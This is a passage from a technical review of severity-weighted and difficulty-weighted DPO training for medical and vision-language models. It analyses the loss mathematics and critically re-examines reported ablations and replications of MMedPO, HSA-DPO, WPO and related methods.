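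| 100 | 4.57 | 5.69 | 1.12 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 10.31 | 1.10 |

Early on, the weighted pair's gap is 2.4 times as large as the unweighted pair's. The difference between the two gaps soon settles near log 3, or 1.10, while both keep growing, so by the last row the weighted gap is only 12% larger.

Real pairs share the model's parameters, so a training step that improves the fit to one pair can worsen the fit to another. When pairs conflict in this way, the model more often fits the one with the larger weight. This is probably the main way severity weights matter on one-sided data, and it happens only when the model cannot resolve the conflict in the training time available.

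Some variants of DPO have a finite target gap. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes conservative DPO, which assumes that a fixed share of the labels is wrong. If that share is 10%, the target gap is logit(0.9), or 2.20. Weighting the whole pair does not change this target, so a developer who wanted a wider gap for severe errors would need to add a margin or assume a smaller error share for those pairs.

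### Weights that fade during training

Research on image and text classifiers suggests that even the trade-offs can disappear if training goes on long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with the two classes weighted in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected how many test images the networks called dogs early in training, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set). On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks that shared a weighting but started from different random parameters agreed slightly less, at 78%.

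The explanation comes from earlier theory on linear classifiers. When a model can separate the training examples perfectly, the logistic loss has no minimum at finite parameter values, so the parameters keep growing during training. The examples nearest the decision boundary increasingly dominate the loss, and the boundary approaches the position that leaves the widest gap between it and those examples. That limiting position depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. DPO on one-sided data has the same kind of loss, with Δ in place of the classifier's score, so a similar result is plausible.

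Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally analysed this fading and extended the analysis to weights that the model learns during training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved a related result for weights that change from step to step. (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) For a linear model with more parameters than examples, every update is a combination of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable by such updates fits all the data, so any weighting that brings the training error to zero reaches that solution. They extend this to very wide neural networks, provided that each weight settles at a positive value. This argument covers regression with squared error, but they also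 prove that weighted and unweighted models end up similar in classification, which is closer to DPO's task of telling two answers apart. Ming and colleagues' difficulty weights may still fall outside these results, because they approach zero as the model separates the two answers.

Perfect fitting also restricts when the weighted optimum derived above applies. If 100 clinicians judge the same two answers and 20 dissent, no model can satisfy all 100 pairs, and the optimum in the first table is a real limit. Most preference sets, however, have one judgement per pair, so a large model can memorise the dissenting votes along with the rest without having to compromise. Byrd and Lipton tested something close to this by giving 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label. The network could still fit every label, and the weights had little lasting effect.

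Stopping training early preserves the effect of the weights. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also preserves it, but the strength of the effect then depends on the size of the penalty as well as the weights. Zhai and colleagues show that unless regularisation is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data, the result stays close to unweighted training. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not preserve the effect. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect that reweighting could not undo. This suggests that adding new pairs about dangerous errors to a medical preference set may change the model more than raising the weights of existing pairs.

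Evidence for DPO itself is indirect. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracked the total weight DPO gave each of 100 pairs as two small GPT-2 models trained on human preference data. After one epoch the totals were nearly uniform. By 1,000 epochs a small group of pairs accounted for much of the total weight, and this concentration was greater in the larger model. The pattern resembles the way boundary examples dominate in classifiers, but the study measured only the weights DPO produces itself and did not test added severity weights.

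Ordinary DPO training is also much shorter. Zhou and colleagues report training with WPO, a weighting method described below, for one or two epochs. Byrd and Lipton's most strongly weighted versions of BERT, a text model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs, took more than 100 epochs to settle. Severity weights therefore probably still have an effect when DPO stops, but the size of that effect may depend as much on the learning rate and the number of epochs as on the severity scale.

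### What the Adam optimiser cancels

The average size of the weights matters less than their ratios. Language-model training usually uses Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If every pair has a weight of 3 instead of 1, both the numerator and the denominator triple, so the step stays the same except for the effect of a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero.

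Read literally, MMedPO's rescaling rule would give every pair scored by language models a weight of 0.75. If those pairs made up the whole training set, training with Adam would be almost identical to plain DPO, because Adam largely cancels a constant multiplier on the loss. The cancellation is incomplete if the loss also contains an unweighted term or if the multiplier changes during training. Adam does not cancel differences in weight between pairs, so a pair with weight 3 in a batch of pairs with weight 1 still has three times its usual influence on the direction of the batch's gradient.

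### Why the preferred answer can become less probable

DPO rewards a wider gap between the preferred and dispreferred answers, regardless of which answer's probability changes. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a reference model that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.1. Doubling the preferred probability to 0.8 while the other stays at 0.1 gives Δ = log 2, or 0.69. Halving the preferred probability to 0.2 while cutting the other to 0.001 gives Δ = 3.91, and so a lower loss. In the second case, the model gives almost 80% of its probability to answers outside the pair.

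The preferred answer's log-ratio has an upper limit, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the dispreferred answer's can fall indefinitely. If the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4, the limit is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. Long answers have very small probabilities, so their limit is higher, but it is still finite.

Severity weighting can make this worse, depending on where the score enters the loss. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and let c⁺ and c⁻ be the pushes on them. After one small step of ordinary gradient descent on a single pair, the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

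c⁺·|g⁺|² − c⁻·(g⁺·g⁻)

The preferred answer's probability falls if the overlap (g⁺·g⁻)/|g⁺|² exceeds c⁺/c⁻. Under plain DPO, a pair weight or a margin, c⁺ and c⁻ are equal, so the threshold is 1. A pair weight of 3 therefore triples the change that plain DPO would have made, whether up or down. A rejected-term weight S lowers the threshold to 1/S, so with S = 3 the preferred answer loses probability once the overlap exceeds one third. Two answers that differ only in "day" and "week" probably overlap far more than that. This suggests that HSA-DPO's form is riskiest for severe errors in otherwise correct text, which is where dosing errors typically occur.

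One remedy is to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer. Cho and colleagues note that with common settings (β = 0.1 and a coefficient of 1) this term outweighs DPO's push on the preferred answer at least tenfold and can draw the model away from the reference. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the dispreferred answer's probability in the loss with a weighted average of its probability under the trained model (weight λ) and under the reference model (weight 1 − λ). Driving the trained model's probability to zero then reduces the loss by only a limited amount. For a single pair, if the loss falls at every step, the preferred answer keeps at least 1 − λ times its original probability.

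A falling probability is not always harmful. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained speech generators on pairs in which expert speech was always preferred to the model's own. With real recordings as the preferred examples, DPO lowered the average log-probability of expert speech by 0.348 per token, and the word error rate of one generator rose from 3.87% to 4.59%. When the expert speech came from a stronger synthesiser, the log-probability fell by 0.318, but the error rate improved to 3.27%. These are point estimates from speech models, so they are weak evidence for the size of the effect in medicine. They show that developers need to check what the model generates, since the lost probability may go to a better phrasing of the weekly dose or to a third, equally dangerous schedule.

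### Severity times the chance of the error

A severity score leaves out how likely the model is to make the error. The expected harm of a model's answers to a prompt is the sum of π_θ(y|x)·s(y) over all possible answers y, and its gradient is

Σ_y π_θ(y|x) · s(y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)

To reduce expected harm, training should push against each wrong answer in proportion to its severity multiplied by its current probability. An error of severity 3 that the model makes once in 1,000 answers contributes 0.003 to expected harm. An error of severity 1 that it makes once in 20 contributes 0.05, about 17 times as much. Weighting by severity alone would push harder against the rarer error.

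If the dispreferred answers are sampled from the model being trained, common errors already appear more often in the data, so severity alone is the right weight. Multiplying by the error's probability would count that probability twice. If the errors come from another source, such as Savage and colleagues' randomly chosen wrong options, the right weight is severity times π_θ(y|x)/q(y|x), where q(y|x) is the probability that the other source produces the error.

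*WPO* (weighted preference optimisation; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights pairs by the current model's probabilities, not by severity. If pairs of answers were drawn repeatedly from the current model, and only those that the preference set can label were kept, each labelled pair would appear in proportion to π_θ(y⁺|x)·π_θ(y⁻|x). WPO therefore multiplies the pair's DPO loss by that product and updates the weight as the model changes. Because the probabilities of whole answers are tiny and vary enormously, WPO replaces them with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, adjusted so that answers the model would typically write get weights near 1.

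AlpacaEval 2 uses an automatic judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4-turbo. Averaged over five runs, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.4% with WPO and 20.6% with DPO for a Mistral model, and 33.8% and 28.2% for a Llama 3 model. Weighting only by the dispreferred answer's probability worked about as well as the full method, but weighting only by the preferred answer's was worse than plain DPO in most settings. This agrees with the expected-harm argument, in which the probability that matters is the error's. The training data covered helpfulness and truthfulness but not safety.

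But the geometric mean is a poor measure of how likely a medical error is. Suppose two 20-token answers differ in one word, and the model gives "week" a probability of 0.9 and "day" 0.01. The answer with "day", which is an overdose, is 90 times less probable, but its geometric mean is only 20% lower, so WPO's weight would barely reflect the difference.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that WPO does not divide the current model's probability by the source model's, which is necessary to correct for answers that came from another model. WPO's weight is correct only if the source produced all answers with equal probability, which no trained language model does. They still consider it a reasonable heuristic when the source's probabilities are unknown. They report that WPO consistently improved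 on DPO in their experiments, but it had the higher win rate in three of six settings, with the largest gain from 43.7% to 47.0% and the largest loss from 67.6% to 64.5%. Five of the six settings had only one run.

The exact ratio is also hard to use. Over a whole answer it can vary so much that a few pairs dominate training, which reduces the effective sample size. Ackermann and colleagues apply the ratio to a separate reward model. In their main language-model experiments, they raise it to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 20,000 into about 1.01.

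There is also evidence against concentrating on a model's most likely errors. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on programming and mathematics, keeping the preferred answers fixed and changing only the source of the wrong ones. Wrong answers from smaller models gave better results than the model's own mistakes. For a 14-billion-parameter model, 63.28% of programs passed their tests when the wrong answers came from a one-billion-parameter model, compared with 59.73% when they came from a model of its own size. Among wrong answers from a single source, those to which the reference model assigned lower probability also worked better (63.14% compared with 61.88% in one comparison).

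Cai and colleagues suggest that a likely mistake is often a near miss, which shares so much with the correct answer that DPO has little to contrast. Wrong programs that they reassigned to unrelated prompts still worked better than gibberish of the same length, so part of the benefit did not depend on specific errors. Their experiments measure average success, not harm, so they don't refute the expected-harm formula. The formula identifies which errors are most worth reducing, but a DPO step on a near-miss pair may be an inefficient way to reduce them. The methotrexate overdose is a near miss, and a larger weight would not give DPO more to contrast.

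## With-and-without comparisons by the methods' own authors

The most direct way to test weighting is to train two models on the same preference pairs with the same settings, using the weights for only one. Zhu and colleagues did this for MMedPO, and Xiao and colleagues did it for HSA-DPO. Both groups report gains from weighting, but most are small compared with the improvement from training on the pairs without weights. Neither group reports repeated training runs, which would show how much the results vary by chance.

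### What MMedPO weights

MMedPO starts from LLaVA-Med-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about medical images and writes reports on them. The preferred answer is always the reference answer or report, and the dispreferred examples come in two types. The first type is a hallucinated answer. Zhu and colleagues sampled several answers from the model and had GPT-4o choose the one that most clearly contradicted the reference. If none was wrong enough, GPT-4o wrote a false answer by inserting errors into the reference's descriptions of lesions. The second type keeps the reference text but adds random noise to the scan over the diseased region, which a tool called MedKLIP locates. The model therefore learns to assign the reference text a higher probability with the clean image than with the noisy one.

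Three medical language models, two from the Med42 family and BioMistral, scored the hallucinated answers over up to five rounds. Each later model can copy the score it is given or reply "agree", so agreement is easy to reach and may partly reflect whichever score came first. The instructions don't ask about harm, so even a large, well-replicated gain from these weights would support weighting by relevance, and only indirectly weighting by severity.

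### The gains with hallucinated answers

Zhu and colleagues tested the models on two sets of questions about medical images, SLAKE and VQA-RAD, and two sets of chest X-ray reports, IU-Xray and MIMIC-CXR. They averaged several scores for each set, and the table shows these averages for models trained only on hallucinated answers.

| Test set | Size | No weights | Weights from one scorer | Weights from several scorers |
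|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 1,061 questions | 55.65 | 56.09 | 57.62 |
| VQA-RAD | 451 questions | 47.23 | 48.67 | 51.14 |
| IU-Xray | 590 reports | 10.95 | 15.66 | 15.86 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 200 reports | 6.55 | 6.58 | 6.86 |

The paper's own with-and-without comparison mixes the last two columns. Its reported SLAKE rise, from 55.65 to 57.62, matches the run with several scorers, while its figures for the other three sets match the runs with one. The SLAKE gain shrinks from 1.97 points to 0.44 if one scorer is used throughout, and the VQA-RAD gain grows from 1.44 to 3.91 if several are used. Mixing the columns doesn't consistently favour the method, but it hides how much the result depends on the scoring procedure.

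The separate scores are less uniform than the averages. The plain DPO model in the paper's main results is probably the unweighted model from the ablation, since their question-answering averages are almost exactly the same. If so, weights from one scorer raised SLAKE accuracy on closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers, from 62.02% to 64.18%, but lowered recall on open questions from 49.30% to 47.99%. On MIMIC-CXR, the weights had almost no effect. All six detailed scores were slightly lower with the one-scorer weights than without them, although the average in the ablation is 0.03 higher. Four of the six were identical to two decimal places to those of LLaVA-Med before any preference training.

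Zhu and colleagues report that weighting improved report generation by 18.5% on average. This is the mean of four relative gains, two on IU-Xray (43% and 30%) and two on MIMIC-CXR (each 1% or less), so it mostly reflects the IU-Xray results.

The IU-Xray gain is also difficult to interpret clinically, because all the report scores measure overlap with the wording of the reference report. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, and METEOR matches single words while allowing for synonyms. "There is a collapsed lung" and "there is no collapsed lung" therefore overlap almost completely. Most of the improvement was in ROUGE-L, from 12.95 to 19.66, and METEOR, from 17.13 to 22.65. A model could make some of this improvement by matching the references' length without becoming more accurate, as DPO models did in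 *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*.

Small gains could also be due to chance. If a model answers 65% of VQA-RAD's 451 questions correctly, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 2.2 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces that error, but variation between training runs adds to it. With one reported run per condition, a gain of one or two points is at most weak evidence of an improvement.

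### The gains with noised images

For the damaged images, the weight is MedKLIP's confidence that it has found the lesion. Weighting raised the VQA-RAD average from 45.94 to 46.97, IU-Xray from 19.30 to 25.00 and MIMIC-CXR from 7.17 to 7.24. It is unclear whether weighting raised or lowered the SLAKE score. The ablation table shows a rise from 60.59 to 60.88, but another table in the same paper gives the weighted score as 59.88, which is also the average of the separate open and closed scores. The 60.88 may be a typing error, in which case weighting lowered the score by 0.71.

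Another experiment raises doubts about the explanation for the IU-Xray gain. Zhu and colleagues argue that noise in the wrong place makes a bad training pair, so pairs with a confident location should count for more. Yet when they spread the noise over the whole image, the IU-Xray average was 24.88, almost the same as the 25.00 with noise on the lesion. They don't say whether they weighted the whole-image pairs. If they did, the location of the noise made almost no difference on this test set, so it is hard to see why confidence in the location should add 5.7 points. If they didn't, unweighted pairs with noise over the whole image did much better than unweighted pairs with noise on the lesion (19.30), which also contradicts the argument.

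Changing the pairs often had a larger effect than weighting them. Without weights, replacing hallucinated answers with noised images raised the SLAKE average by 4.94 points and the IU-Xray average by 8.35, though it lowered VQA-RAD by 1.29. The paper's headline improvements of 14.2% on questions and 51.7% on reports don't measure the effect of the weights, because they compare the full method with earlier methods that used other pairs.

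### Which weights did MMedPO use?

The strength of the weighting is also unclear. Taken literally, the rescaling values in the appendix would give every pair the minimum weight of 0.75. According to the main text, however, the rule uses the mean and variance of the original scores. If those scores are roughly normal and the rule divides by their standard deviation, about 77% of pairs would have the minimum weight and 11% the maximum of 1.25.

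If every weight was 0.75, the experiment did not test weighting, and the differences between the "weighted" and unweighted runs would mostly reflect chance. The difference between using one scorer and several, which reaches 4.78 points on VQA-RAD's closed questions, would also mostly reflect chance. A misprint is more likely, but the text alone does not establish which weights produced the results, so it would be worth checking the released code before building on them.

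### HSA-DPO and general image descriptions

Xiao and colleagues did set out to weight errors by severity, but they meant how badly an error misdescribes a scene, not how much medical harm it could do. On their scale, a minor hallucination barely affects the portrayal of the scene, a moderate one gets a noticeable detail wrong but leaves the scene understandable, and a major one fundamentally changes the viewer's understanding. Their motivating example is that inventing an object should count for more than getting a colour wrong.

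HSA-DPO's developers trained two general image models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat, with their method and with plain DPO. Object HalBench and AMBER measure how often a model's image descriptions contain hallucinations. AMBER also measures coverage, the share of objects in the image that the description mentions.

| Model and training | Object HalBench: descriptions with hallucinations | AMBER: descriptions with hallucinations | AMBER: coverage |
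|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untrained | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5, HSA-DPO | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, untrained | 36.0% | 31.0% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, DPO | 14.3% | 19.7% | 53.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, HSA-DPO | 11.0% | 19.0% | 52.4% |

HSA-DPO did better than plain DPO on every hallucination measure for both models. This consistency is the best evidence in its favour, but the measures overlap, so they are not independent confirmations. Coverage fell slightly for both models, which suggests that part of the improvement came from leaving more out.

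Plain DPO accounted for most of the total improvement, 39.6 of the 41.0 points for LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench. The quality of the preference pairs mattered far more than the severity score. When Xiao and colleagues skipped the detection model and had the rewriting model correct descriptions without information on where the errors were, the hallucination rate was 42.1%, close to the untrained model's.

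The difference between 6.7% and 5.3% may come from only four descriptions. Xiao and colleagues don't give the size of the Object HalBench test, but all four percentages for DPO and HSA-DPO fit a set of 300. If so, LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated in 20 descriptions after plain DPO and 16 after HSA-DPO, and Qwen-VL-Chat in 43 and 33. If the descriptions are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference for LLaVA-1.5 is about 1.9 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the difference is 3.3 points and the standard error is about 2.7.

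The ablation also measures severity directly. GPT-4V rated the descriptions from LLaVA-1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the average fell from 0.65 with plain DPO to 0.60 with HSA-DPO. That is a drop of about 8%, compared with about 14% for the share of AMBER descriptions with hallucinations. If the severity score mainly prevented the worst errors, average severity should fall faster than the number of faulty descriptions. GPT-4V may count errors that AMBER's object lists miss, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. GPT-4V also helped annotate the data behind the training scores, so its rating is not an independent check.

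Even if the gains are real, they may not come from treating severe errors differently from minor ones. HSA-DPO multiplies the dispreferred answer's log-ratio by a severity score that usually differs from 1, so it also changes how much dispreferred answers count overall relative to preferred ones. The ablation compares it only with plain DPO, where the factor is 1 for every pair. A model trained with one constant factor, equal to the average severity score, might have improved just as much.

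### When plain DPO is a poor baseline

A weighting method can beat plain DPO either because its weights are informative or because plain DPO damages the model and the weights limit that damage. Ming and colleagues' work on medical calculation illustrates this ambiguity. Their weights measure difficulty rather than severity, but their ablation is unusually thorough. They first fine-tuned Llama3 8B to write short programs for clinical calculations, such as kidney function or a drug dose. They then collected about 1,500 faulty programs from the fine-tuned model, paired each with the correct one, and used the pairs for preference training.

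| Training after fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.39% |
| DPO | 41.36% |
| Difficulty-weighted DPO | 47.68% |
| DPO plus fine-tuning loss | 46.28% |
| Difficulty-weighted DPO plus fine-tuning loss | 54.20% |
| Difficulty-weighted DPO plus adaptive fine-tuning loss | 55.34% |

Plain DPO lowered the model's score by 13 points. Compared with plain DPO, the difficulty weights brought gains of 6.32 points without the fine-tuning loss and 7.92 with it, but weighted DPO on its own still left the model almost 7 points below its starting score. The full method, which gives the fine-tuning loss more weight where the difficulty weight is low, finished 0.95 points above the starting score, a gain of about ten of the 1,048 test questions. Difficulty weights approach zero for pairs that the model already separates clearly, so they may have helped mainly by stopping DPO from pushing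 those pairs further. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model learns more from hard pairs.

The small overall gain also averages over large rises and falls in individual categories. For Llama3, accuracy on dosage questions rose from 42.50% to 65.00%, while accuracy on questions about physical measurements fell from 92.53% to 83.82%. For Mistral 7B, dosage accuracy stayed at 45.00%, and the only reported category to improve was laboratory calculations. Mistral 7B's results therefore don't support the conclusion that the method makes prescribing safer, which a developer might draw from Llama3's dosage results alone.

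Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, found similar damage on medical examination questions. They paired each official answer with one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. With DPO, Phi-3-mini scored 60.0% on exact match, 8 points below supervised fine-tuning, and Qwen2.5 7B scored 63.0%, more than 14 points below. Llama 3.2 3B did better with DPO, scoring 64.0% compared with 57.0% for supervised fine-tuning. Savage and colleagues built pairs in much the same way and found gains of 7 to 8 points over fine-tuning, so using random wrong options does not always do harm.

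Tanna and Jindal attribute the difference to what the models already knew. A random option is often so implausible that a strong model learns little from rejecting it, but a weaker model may still benefit. In the two failed runs, the training loss fell almost to zero around step 400 and then rose part of the way back, which they interpret as early exploitation of the loss followed by a collapse in the variety of answers. If this explanation is right, severity weights would not help much with pairs whose rejected option is implausible, because a grossly dangerous option could have a high severity score even though the model would never choose it.

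These results call for caution because each DPO figure comes from one training run and 500 test questions, and because the scoring is puzzling. Tanna and Jindal describe exact match as requiring the official answer word for word. Any such answer would also get full marks for word overlap, so average overlap should be at least as high as the exact-match rate. For fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, however, average overlap is 0.145 and the exact-match rate is 0.680. Exact match was probably scored more loosely than described. On word overlap, DPO was almost level with fine-tuning for Phi-3-mini, at 0.143, and below it for both other models, including the one for which it had scored higher on exact match.

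### Fewer targeted errors, more of the others

Weighting directs a model's limited capacity towards some errors and away from others, so an evaluation also needs to count the errors that weren't targeted. Ming and colleagues did this by sorting the faulty programs by hand. With their full method, the number of programs with minor errors, such as a wrong coefficient or a wrongly extracted value, fell from 360 to 312. The number with substantial errors, such as a missing step or a failure to run, rose from 87 to 144. The rise is a plausible side effect of difficulty weighting, which emphasises near misses, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the rest of the training.

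"Minor" and "substantial" describe the programs, not the danger to patients. A program that crashes gives no dose, and the user notices at once, whereas one with a single wrong conversion factor can return a believable dose that is ten times too high. Replacing minor errors with substantial ones might therefore reduce the danger. Ming and colleagues did not grade the errors for clinical harm, so their counts can't show whether this happened.

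In 2024, Banerjee and colleagues found a similar trade-off in what they believed was the first use of DPO on a medical model that reads images. Their token weights target invented references to earlier scans, and γ sets the weight of all other lines, from 1 (plain DPO) down to 0. The test set had 1,383 chest X-ray studies, and radiologists or radiology residents also checked the output for 33 of them without knowing which model had written it.

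| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier scan | RadGraph-F1 (higher is better) | Expert check: reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 0.201 | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.260 | 61% |
| Plain DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 0.194 | 64% |
| γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.175 | 85% |
| γ = 0 | 0.39 | 0.197 | 70% |

RadGraph-F1 compares the findings in a generated report with those in the original. Plain DPO removed about two thirds of the invented references and barely changed clinical accuracy. The version with γ = 0.5 removed more, but its RadGraph-F1 was significantly lower than plain DPO's, with no overlap between the confidence intervals. In the expert check, 28 of its 33 reports had an error likely to affect the patient's care, compared with 21 for plain DPO. Banerjee and colleagues describe this as slightly worse clinical accuracy, which understates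 a difference of seven reports in 33, though the sample is too small for a reliable estimate.

These results don't establish that the token weights themselves caused the difference. The most extreme result on both suppression and accuracy came from γ = 0.5, which is halfway between the other two settings. If token weighting had a steady effect, γ = 0 would have gone further in the same direction. Each setting had only one training run, from which the team saved a version of the model every 2,000 steps and kept the one that ranked best on a mixture of accuracy and invented references. Chance in the training or in that choice could account for much of the difference. The reported intervals cover variation between studies in the test set but not between training runs.

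Still, measuring only the targeted error would have been misleading. The γ = 0.5 version did clearly best on that error, but radiologists who looked at whole reports found more serious mistakes in it than in any other version. An evaluation of a severity-weighted model therefore needs to count all errors that could affect care, including those with low weights.

### Severity isolated in a model that asks questions

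Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the clearest comparison of severity weights with equal weights in *Beyond Information Seeking*, though they do not use DPO. They trained Qwen3-4B to choose the next question to ask a patient. The patients are synthetic, and each has one of nine conditions with overlapping symptoms. A separate statistical classifier, the same for every version of the model, turns the answers into disease probabilities and makes the diagnosis, so the language model affects the outcome only through the questions it asks.

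The training labels come from a calculation of expected cost. A wrong diagnosis costs between 1 and 3, depending on the severity of the disease the patient really has, and declining to give a diagnosis costs 0.5. At any point in the conversation, the risk R(h) is the expected cost of the best available decision:

R(h) = min_d Σ_y p(y|h) · C(d,y)

Here h is what the patient has said so far, p(y|h) is the probability of disease y, and C(d,y) is the cost of decision d when the disease is y. The value of a question is how much it lowers this risk, averaged over the patient's possible answers. The language model then learns by ordinary fine-tuning to ask the question with the highest value.

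Suppose the classifier gives a 55% chance to mild condition X, 30% to mild condition Z and 15% to dangerous condition Y. One possible question would identify Z for certain, and another would identify Y. If every wrong diagnosis has a weight of 1, the question about Z lowers the risk by 0.30 and the question about Y by only 0.15. If missing Y has a weight of 3, the reductions are 0.15 and 0.20, and the question about Y becomes the better choice. This method multiplies the severity score by a probability, as the expected-harm argument requires, and takes the score from the dataset's fixed grade for each disease rather than from a language model's judgement of how bad an answer is.

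Li and colleagues compared three versions that had the same starting model, training situations and settings. One asked the questions that most reduced uncertainty about the disease. The other two minimised risk, one weighting all errors equally and the other weighting them by severity. Of the 1,000 test patients, 667 had a condition in the upper half of the severity scale.

| Basis for choosing questions | Accuracy | Missed high-severity cases | Average number of questions |
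|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing uncertainty | 91.1% | 6.45% (43 patients) | 2.16 |
| Equal costs | 91.3% | 6.90% (46 patients) | 2.51 |
| Severity costs | 93.1% | 4.35% (29 patients) | 2.29 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the costs reflect severity. Severity costs prevented 17 of 46 high-severity misses, a reduction with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points. Errors on the other 333 patients hardly changed, with 41 under equal costs and 40 under severity costs, as inferred from the table. In this test, then, the model did not make fewer serious errors by making more mild ones, which is the usual worry about cost-sensitive methods. However, two thirds of the patients counted as high-severity, so there were few mild cases in which extra errors could have appeared.

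The equal-cost version had only one training run, while the other two had three each. High-severity misses averaged 6.45% when the model reduced uncertainty and 4.55% when it used severity costs. The severity-cost runs varied by about half a percentage point, much less than the 2.55-point difference between severity and equal costs. Chance is therefore a less likely explanation for that difference, but the comparison between severity and equal costs, which isolates the effect of severity, still needs repeating.

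Part of the benefit may depend on when the conversation ends. In the main test, questioning stops once the severity-weighted risk falls to 0.20 or below, and the severity-cost version has learned to reduce that risk. Li and colleagues also tested the models without this stopping rule, using a fixed number of questions. After one question, the severity-cost version missed slightly more high-severity cases than the version that reduced uncertainty (38.5% compared with 37.0%). After ten questions, the severity-cost version missed 42 patients and the other version missed 45. After fifteen, they missed 26 and 30. These differences are far smaller than the 29 and 43 in the main test. Li and colleagues did not report results for the equal-cost version with a fixed number of questions, so it is unclear how much of the 17-patient difference would remain without the stopping rule.

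## Reruns by other groups and tests with uniform or random weights

Two independent groups have tried HSA-DPO and MMedPO, and neither found that the weighted method clearly beat simpler training. Both reruns differ from the original experiments in ways that limit what can be concluded from them. An experiment with token weights replaced the calculated weights with their average or with random numbers, a control that the HSA-DPO and MMedPO comparisons lack. Using the average alone preserved much of the benefit.

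### HSA-DPO on the same preference pairs

Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 8,386 preference pairs that Xiao and colleagues released for HSA-DPO. One run used plain DPO. Another used the same settings but applied the released severity scores to the dispreferred answers. Two more runs combined a severity margin with altered pairs.

| Training | Object HalBench: descriptions with hallucinations (CHAIRs) | AMBER: descriptions with hallucinations | AMBER: coverage |
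|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.00% | 35.90% | 51.70% |
| Plain DPO | 37.67% | 25.20% | 49.90% |
| HSA-DPO | 38.00% | 25.10% | 50.00% |
| Margin, pairs checked without examples | 36.00% | 25.50% | 49.60% |
| Margin, pairs checked with two examples | 40.33% | 26.90% | 50.40% |

HSA-DPO's original advantage over plain DPO did not reappear. All five Object HalBench percentages are consistent with a test of 300 descriptions. If that was the test size, 113 descriptions contained hallucinations with plain DPO and 114 with HSA-DPO. The results for individual hallucinated objects were mixed, with HSA-DPO slightly better on Object HalBench (11.74 compared with 11.98) and slightly worse on AMBER (5.50 compared with 5.20).

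It is too early to call this a failed replication. The base model, the pairs and the form of the loss were the same, but Alqahtani and colleagues scored the tests locally and warn that their procedure may not match the published ones. Even before training, the model hallucinated in 53.0% of Object HalBench descriptions in their tests, compared with 46.3% in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. Plain DPO also lowered hallucination rates by much less, by 15.3 percentage points instead of 39.6 on Object HalBench and by 10.7 instead of 20.9 on AMBER. Either the training was weaker, with one pass through the data and about 262 updates, or the scoring was stricter.

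If the benefit of severity scores grows in proportion to the benefit of DPO, this rerun had little chance of detecting it on Object HalBench. In the original experiment, the scores added about 3.5% to plain DPO's improvement for this model. The same proportion in the rerun would be half a percentage point, or one or two descriptions in 300. AMBER is a slightly better test. The scores originally added 10% on that benchmark, which would be about 1.1 points in the rerun, and the observed difference was 0.1. That counts somewhat against HSA-DPO, but Alqahtani and colleagues did not repeat any run with a different random seed, so even a one-point difference could be due to chance.

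### The severity margin on altered pairs

The two margin runs used the same margin but had the lowest and highest Object HalBench scores of the four trained models, 4.3 points apart. That margin is too small to have much effect, so the gap is more likely due to the preference pairs or chance.

The pairs did differ. LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrote the preferred answer in many of the pairs that the two commercial models had rejected. When the checking instructions contained no examples, 244 rewrites passed a further check, which brought the total to 8,062 pairs. With two worked examples, 746 rewrites passed. Almost one in ten of the 7,874 training pairs then had a preferred answer written by LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that Alqahtani and colleagues were about to train. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates in half of its descriptions, so it is a doubtful source of preferred answers, even if GPT-4.1-mini approved each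 one.

Alqahtani and colleagues point out that filtering, rewriting, the loss and the number of pairs changed together, so the 1.7-point advantage over plain DPO can't be attributed to the margin. Isolating the margin's effect would require training with plain DPO on the same 8,062 pairs.

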